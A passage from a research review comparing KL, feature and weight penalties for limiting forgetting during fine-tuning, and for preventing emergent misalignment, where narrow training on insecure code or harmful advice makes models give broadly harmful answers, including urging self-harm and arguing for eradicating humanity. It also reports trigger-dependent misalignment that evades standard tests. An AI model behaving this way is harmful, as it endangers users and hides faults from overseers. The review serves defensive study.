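Two experiments on the small network went beyond correlation. On the digit task, any digit with the right parity counted as correct, so many labellings were perfectly accurate. The researchers calculated the one with the smallest KL from the starting model and used it for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with RL. They also trained a network on the outputs of an RL-trained one, and it matched the RL network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In this setting, forgetting depended on which answers the network learned to give much more than on the algorithm used to train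 it.

### Why RL stays close without a KL penalty

RL trains on-policy, meaning on responses the current model has just written, and it also learns from wrong responses by making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate these two features, and found that RL forgets less because its data is on-policy. An on-policy method that learned only from correct responses forgot about as little as ordinary RL. A method that learned from both right and wrong responses written by other models forgot about as much as supervised training.

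Suppose a question has one wrong answer, A, and two right ones, B and C. If the model samples its own answers and trains only on the correct ones, it becomes more likely to give B and C but keeps their relative probabilities. Supervised training instead teaches the model to reproduce whatever answers the labels contain.

| Policy | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) | Reverse KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
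| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Trained on labels that always give C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

No policy that is always right can have a smaller reverse KL than 0.92. Let S be the starting model's total probability of a right answer (here 0.4), and let π_S be its distribution over right answers alone. Any policy q that gives only right answers satisfies

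KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π_S) − log S

The last term is 0.92 for every such policy, and KL(q ‖ π_S) is zero only when q = π_S.

From this, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest perfect policy, under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. In the experiments by Li, Zheng and colleagues described earlier, small transformers and Qwen models moved away from the closest policy when trained without a KL penalty. On-policy sampling therefore makes a small KL likely but doesn't guarantee it.

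### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised training, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU, supervised training gained 11.1 points there and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tasks, while GRPO gained 14.6 and had no average drop.

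Their supervised runs trained on correct responses from either a 70-billion-parameter Llama or the starting model. For the two smallest models, they also measured the forward KL on 100 examples of the new task. In the table, "drop" is the average number of percentage points lost on other tasks.

| Model and training data or method | IFEval: KL | IFEval: drop | MMLU: KL | MMLU: drop | Countdown: KL | Countdown: drop |
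|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, own responses | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, larger model's responses | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, own responses | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, larger model's responses | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

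GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop in all six cases. But of the two supervised runs, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six cases. KL values are also hard to compare across tasks. Training Llama with GRPO on Countdown gave a KL of 70.6 and no drop, while training Qwen on its own MMLU responses gave a KL of only 3.0 and a drop of 14 points.

Over all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line explains a share of 0.27 of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve, so their 0.71 isn't directly comparable. The very large Countdown values also distort a straight-line fit, but putting KL on a logarithmic scale raises the correlation only to about 0.6. In these experiments, KL distinguishes RL from supervised training better than it ranks supervised runs.

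The runs on the model's own responses don't fit the theory above. Keeping only the starting model's correct responses should give the closest perfect policy, yet these runs forgot far more than GRPO. Their KL was also large, so training evidently overshot the distribution it was aiming at. This may be because the models memorised particular wordings while training for two epochs on at most five responses per prompt. A smaller learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models also learned the task less well. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new responses at the start of each epoch, supervised training on those responses matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the new task, with little or no forgetting.

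They explain the benefit with a simulation that represents a model's knowledge as a curve with two humps, one for old abilities and one for the new task. On-policy training moved the new hump toward its target and left the old one largely intact, while supervised training drew probability away from the old hump to cover the target. The advantage disappeared when the model had only one hump, and on-policy training also began to cause forgetting when the target was far away. So a task very unlike anything the model already does may cause forgetting even with RL.

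### From a predictor to a penalty

Chen and colleagues tested whether penalising KL reduces forgetting by running GRPO with the KL coefficient β set to 0.05 and to zero. Both versions had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except for the Llama models on IFEval. On-policy data had already kept KL small, so there was little for the penalty to reduce.

Supervised fine-tuning has more room for improvement, but there the penalty works against the labels. Take a forward KL penalty, for which the answer is simple. If q is the distribution of the labels and π₀ is the starting model, training minimises

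−Σ q(y) log π(y) − λ Σ π₀(y) log π(y)

apart from a constant. This is ordinary supervised training on a mixture of the labels and the old answers, so its optimum is

π(y) = [q(y) + λπ₀(y)]/(1 + λ)

In the three-answer example, if the labels always give C and λ = 0.5, the trained model gives A 20% of the time, B 10% and C 70%. The penalty reduces the KL partly by bringing back the wrong answer. On-policy training stays close to the starting model by choosing among right answers, as did the closest labelling of the digits. A reverse KL penalty gives different percentages but also keeps A twice as likely as B. A network with enough parameters could learn new answers on some inputs and keep the old ones on others, but the penalty applies to the same inputs as the labels.

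The correlation may also weaken once training optimises KL directly, because a penalty can lower KL on the new task's inputs while still letting the model's behaviour change on other inputs, where forgetting matters. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their language-model runs. In their small-network runs, only one of the five methods had one, at a single coefficient of 0.1.

*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions with a reverse KL penalty at λ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It measured old abilities with five benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. The weaker penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning of the new task without restoring the old abilities. The paper's own method, which restricts the directions in which the weights can move,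 retained those abilities more consistently. These results may apply more to weak penalties than to strong ones, since in the experiments of Elcock and colleagues a coefficient of 0.5 limited unrelated changes in behaviour much more than 0.1 did.

### Weight, feature and output penalties side by side

Direct comparisons on language models are rare. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) notes that methods relying on penalties alone are common for other neural networks but rare for fine-tuning language models on successive tasks. It suggests that low-rank adapters already provide much of the protection.

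*When Synthetic Data Hurts* comes closest to a direct comparison. It fine-tunes a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to retrieve the right skills for an agent's task from a catalogue of 34,396. The training data are mostly synthetic, so fine-tuning could make the model worse at real tasks. The figures below are the average share of the correct skills that appear in the model's top ten results.

| Method | SkillsBench (21 real tasks) | Synthetic tasks (2,414) | Terminal-Bench 2 (10 real tasks) |
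|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.850 |
| Unpenalised adapters, rank 16 | 0.507 | 0.577 | 0.650 |
| Feature penalty | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.850 |
| Output penalty | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.850 |
| EWC | 0.540 | 0.607 | 0.850 |
| L2 penalty toward initial weights | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.850 |

Models trained with each of the four penalties learned the synthetic tasks equally well and kept nearly all their performance on real ones. With only 31 real tasks, small differences between the penalties would be hard to detect. But the results are so similar that the penalties may not have caused them. The paper calls its unpenalised recipe "aggressive" and its penalised one conservative, so gentler training may account for much of the improvement.

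The formulas for the two weight penalties also suggest that the penalties may have had little effect, because both divide the total by the number of trainable parameters. If the adapter weights move by 0.01 on average, the L2 term is about 0.0001, which would barely affect the loss unless its coefficient were very large. Measuring the penalties' effect would require a run with the same conservative recipe and no penalty.

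*From Weights to Features* (2026) reports a clearer difference between penalties. Its penalty limits how far features move in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper measures how much protecting one task restricts the features that the next task needs. Protecting weights restricted the next task's features nearly as much as the protected task's own. Protecting sparse features restricted them only 0.43 to 0.61 times as much.

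That would explain why a weight penalty can fail at every strength. If it protects everything about equally, a coefficient large enough to prevent forgetting also prevents learning. The pattern was milder in the CLIP experiments, where LDIFS preserved old concepts about as well as L2-SP on most datasets but interfered less with the new task.

### Retained scores and retained features

Nearly all these comparisons measure outputs, and a model can produce the same output probabilities even after its features have changed. A benchmark score can also stay the same when those probabilities change. If fine-tuning lowers the probability a model gives the right option in a four-way question from 0.9 to 0.4, the answer still counts as correct as long as no other option reaches 0.4.

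Averaging the weights of two models can change the output even when both models compute the same function. In the earlier toy network, the weights w = 2, v = 1 and w = 4, v = 0.5 both give an output of 2x. Their average, w = 3 and v = 0.75, gives 2.25x, and its feature is 3x instead of the original 2x. Lin and colleagues found that averaging preserved benchmark scores well, but they didn't measure whether it preserved activations.

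A lower score is also poor evidence that a model has lost a feature. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a model can score lower because it now formats its answers differently, so they compared activations as well. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. If so little can restore an ability, the model had probably kept much of what that ability requires.

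## Which penalty stops narrow training from causing broad misbehaviour?

Fine-tuning can damage a language model's good behaviour as well as its abilities. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found it under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

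In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour outside the training domain, caused by fine-tuning and not explained by a loss of capability. By this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice isn't emergently misaligned just because it gives more bad medical advice.

The problem matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a harmful dataset can be hard to spot. The starting model answers general questions safely, so a company might penalize departures from it in every customer's training run. A good penalty would keep those safe answers while still letting customers teach the model something new.

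### KL and LDIFS on the same model

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested an output penalty and a feature penalty on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained low-rank adapters on four datasets of 5,400 training examples each. One contains insecure Python code, and the other three pair innocent questions about law, medicine or security with subtly harmful answers. The output penalty was a KL term (λ = 0.1). The feature penalty was LDIFS (λ = 1), which had protected old concepts well in CLIP. It compared activations for every token at every fifth layer. Both penalties used the fine-tuning examples as anchor inputs.

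The test for emergent misalignment used eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A second test used 30 held-out questions from each training domain, where a high misalignment rate means that the model learned the narrow task.

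| Training data | General misalignment: no penalty | General: KL | General: LDIFS | In-domain misalignment: no penalty | In-domain: KL | In-domain: LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 3.64% | 51.60% | 25.69% | 52.98% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 26.75% | 22.73% | 8.73% | 22.03% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 20.21% | 51.73% | 35.77% | 51.27% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 24.42% | 16.83% | 6.57% | 17.70% |

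The KL penalty removed 90% to 92% of the general misalignment on every dataset, while LDIFS made almost no difference. The drop with KL didn't come from the model giving more incoherent answers, which the scoring rule excludes. After medical training, the share of incoherent answers to general questions fell from 11.2% without a penalty to 0.5% with KL. On the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, KL also cut general misalignment from 35.4% to 2.5% after medical training and from 40.8% to 5.8% after legal training. Kaczér and colleagues give no LDIFS results at that size.

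Each figure comes from a single run. The KL result for legal data is 2.21% here but 2.96% in the hyperparameter search, which gives some idea of the noise. The effect of KL is far larger than that gap, but the small differences between LDIFS and no penalty are probably noise. When the team rescored some of the responses with GPT-4o as the judge, the scores shifted but the ranking of methods stayed the same. Domingues and colleagues warn that rates from such small sets of questions also depend on the questions and the thresholds.

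### What the KL penalty costs

The KL penalty also weakened the narrow lesson. Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment with five coefficients for each penalty. After medical training, the results were:

| Coefficient λ | General misalignment: KL | In-domain: KL | General misalignment: LDIFS | In-domain: LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% | 21.17% | 52.43% |
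| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% | 21.29% | 52.30% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 21.67% | 53.27% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% | 20.42% | 51.33% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.79% | 20.21% | 51.27% |

As the KL coefficient λ rises, general misalignment disappears before in-domain misalignment does. On code, λ = 0.03 came close to the ideal. It cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5%, while in-domain misalignment fell only from 51.6% to 50.2%. No coefficient did as well on legal data. At λ = 0.03, 18.4% of general answers were still misaligned, and at λ = 0.1 the in-domain rate had fallen by more than half.

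The KL penalty is computed only on medical examples, so it is odd that it affects other questions more than medical ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the starting model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on nearer prompts (the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73). If the KL penalty shrinks the overall change, answers to distant prompts may become safe again first. Comparing the penalised run with an unpenalised run stopped early, at the same in-domain score, would test whether the penalty does more than shrink the change.

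Kaczér and colleagues also tested the penalties on harmless tasks. In the first, the model simplifies arithmetic expressions whose operators may have new meanings. For example, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 normally equals 10, but if + and × trade places, it equals 8. In the second, the model answers questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

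| Task | Starting model | No penalty | KL | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| + and × swapped | 0.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| + and × swapped, − and ÷ swapped | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% | 34.9% |
| All four operators reassigned in a cycle | 0.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| Faroese questions | 0.0% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 39.5% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the new operators, but it learned to answer the Faroese questions slightly better than without a penalty. The starting model's probabilities may explain the difference. It presumably gives 6 a high probability as the answer to 4 + 2, so learning the new rule requires a large change in its probabilities. The Faroese answers are phrases from the passage, which may already be fairly probable under the starting model.

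Even so, λ = 0.1 shouldn't block the arithmetic completely. With a forward KL penalty, the mixture formula from the previous section gives the new answer a probability of 1/1.1, or 91%, even if the starting model would never give it. With a reverse KL penalty, a token that has a one-in-a-million probability under the starting model still ends up just below 70%. An answer has several tokens, so accuracy should be lower than this, but not zero. One possible cause of the complete failure is that the code averages the task loss over tokens but sums the KL divergence, which would make the penalty many times stronger than a coefficient of 0.1 normally would.

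The KL penalty can also slow learning in RL. Kaczér and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, with three random seeds per setting. Accuracy started at 66.3% and rose to 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% at β = 0.1 and 78.3% at β = 0.3. At β = 1 it fell to 61.3%.

Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing ordinary, harmless instructions into the training data, rather than using a penalty. These instructions make up 5% of the data, and they choose examples to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than a misaligned one does. After medical training, this reduced general misalignment to 1.5% and left in-domain misalignment at 52.4%. The model also still learned the swapped operators.

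Such results may not rule out broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three other remedies, including diluting the bad data with harmless examples. In all three cases, models that did well on standard questions could still become broadly misaligned when the prompt contained certain triggers, which were hard to predict. The paper didn't test KL penalties, but a model trained with one could have the same problem.

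### Why LDIFS changed nothing

The LDIFS result may mean that features are the wrong thing to constrain. LDIFS adds up squared changes over every feature, so a small shift in an important direction barely raises the penalty. Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 that such a shift can matter a lot. LDIFS may therefore have kept the features close overall but allowed the few changes that cause misalignment.

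The other reading is that the penalty was too weak to hold the features in place at all. Kaczér and colleagues don't report how far the features moved, which would show which reading is right, but their other results favour this one. A penalty that held the features in place should have had some effect on what the model learned, but the model learned the harmful task, the swapped operators and the Faroese questions about as well with LDIFS as without it. Making the coefficient a hundred times larger also had no clear effect on either misalignment rate.

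The experiment's design makes this lack of any effect even harder to reconcile with a working feature penalty. The adapters leave the output layer frozen, so the model can't keep its features and learn a new head, as a classifier can. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and comparing every fifth one leaves only about three above the last comparison. If LDIFS had held the features in place up to that point, those few layers would have had to learn everything. They might have learned some of it, but they probably wouldn't have produced the same scores on every task.

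The size of the penalty depends on how the code scales it. Five layers of 3,584 features make about 3.6 million numbers for a 200-token text. If each number changes by 0.01, the sum of the squares is about 360, while their average is 0.0001. The published formula uses the sum, which at λ = 1 would be far larger than a task loss of around 1. Since the penalty had no effect, the code probably averages or normalises the distance. If it scales the whole vector to unit length, a change of length 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss at λ = 1. Mukhoti and colleagues used normalised features in CLIP with a coefficient of 10, ten times the largest value that Kaczér and colleagues tried.

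The experiment may therefore have compared a very strong output penalty with a very weak feature penalty. A fairer test would be to raise the LDIFS coefficient until it started to reduce in-domain learning, then compare that model's general misalignment with that of a KL-trained model with the same in-domain score.

### Penalising only the features that matter

A different feature penalty has prevented most emergent misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) restricted 20 sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To find them, they trained a misaligned model on bad financial advice and looked for the features whose activity had changed most. They kept those that could make the starting model misaligned by pushing their activity in one direction while it was writing, and could make the misaligned model behave better by pushing it in the other.

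Their penalty, averaged over the tokens of the training answers, is

λ · Σₖ max(0, sₖ(zₖ − zₖ⁰))²

where zₖ is the current activity of feature k, zₖ⁰ is its activity in the starting model on the same text, and sₖ is +1 or −1 depending on which direction leads to misalignment. Changes in the other direction are free. So are changes in every other feature, unless they also affect these 20.

The model learned to give bad financial advice, and the researchers tested it on prompts they had not used to choose the features. Without the penalty, 40% of its answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% at λ = 1,000 and 2.8% at λ = 100,000, though at the higher value 12% of answers were incoherent. Even λ = 1,000 adds only 0.1 to the loss if one feature rises by 0.01 at every token.

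The layers above the penalised one could still adapt to get around the penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence. Penalising the final layer instead was much less effective.

The same 20 features also worked on six other datasets, including one that trains the model to write code with security flaws. At λ = 13,000, the penalty removed 93% of emergent misalignment on average. It lowered performance on the narrow tasks by a relative 4% and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested KL penalties of various strengths. Their own method removed more misalignment than the KL penalties at similar performance on the narrow task.

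This result counts against the idea that features are simply the wrong place for a penalty. It also suggests that a strong penalty may not be enough on its own, because penalising random features, or only those whose activity had changed most, produced little, none or only part of the effect. The random features are a weak comparison, though, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, so a penalty on randomly chosen ones may rarely apply.

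It is less clear whether one set of features can cover every kind of harmful data. Li and colleagues compared the overall directions in which misalignment shifted the Olmo model's activations after different kinds of training. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice worsened its misalignment. A set of 20 features can cover several directions at once, which may be why the financial features transferred to code, but the two teams also used different models and datasets.

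When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs with the penalty on, misalignment gradually returned, even at high coefficients. Freezing the layers above the penalised one didn't prevent this. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the starting model's as the model generated each token removed the misalignment, so the cause lay at or below that layer.

A second search found new features there that could also produce misalignment, and adding them to the penalty kept the rate consistently lower. Training had apparently produced the same behaviour through other directions. A sufficiently strong LDIFS penalty would leave fewer ways to produce it, because LDIFS penalises changes in all directions at several layers, but it might also prevent the model from learning the narrow task.

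### Training on without the penalty

The benefit of a KL penalty can also disappear once the penalty is removed. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a KL penalty can produce a model that gives harmful answers in the training domain without becoming broadly misaligned. But this narrow solution fits the training data less well than the broad one, and a little more training without the penalty brings broad misalignment back.

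Once the penalty is gone, the weights will inevitably move somewhat because nothing balances the task gradient any more, but that doesn't determine where they will go. The model could have fitted the harmful medical answers better and remained normal elsewhere. Since it became broadly misaligned instead, the broad solution seems to be easier for training to find. In line with this, Zhang and colleagues, who measured the activation shifts after narrow training described earlier, tried a range of learning schedules and found none that gave a clearly better-aligned model with a similar or lower training loss.

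The return of misalignment is weaker evidence about what was happening inside the model. The penalised model may have already strengthened the features behind broad misalignment, while the KL penalty only kept them from affecting its answers. It is equally possible that those features stayed close to where they started, and that removing the penalty let the model learn broad misalignment as the starting model would have.

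The speed of the return doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because the penalised model might change faster simply from having already learned part of the harmful task. Speed can also depend on superficial properties of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost immediately, but the effect came largely from differences in response length between the datasets.

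A better test would compare the penalised model's activations with the starting model's on general questions before anyone removes the penalty. If the misalignment features are more active but the answers are safe, the penalty has constrained only the outputs. If the features' activity is unchanged, the penalty has also limited the internal change, at least for those features and questions.
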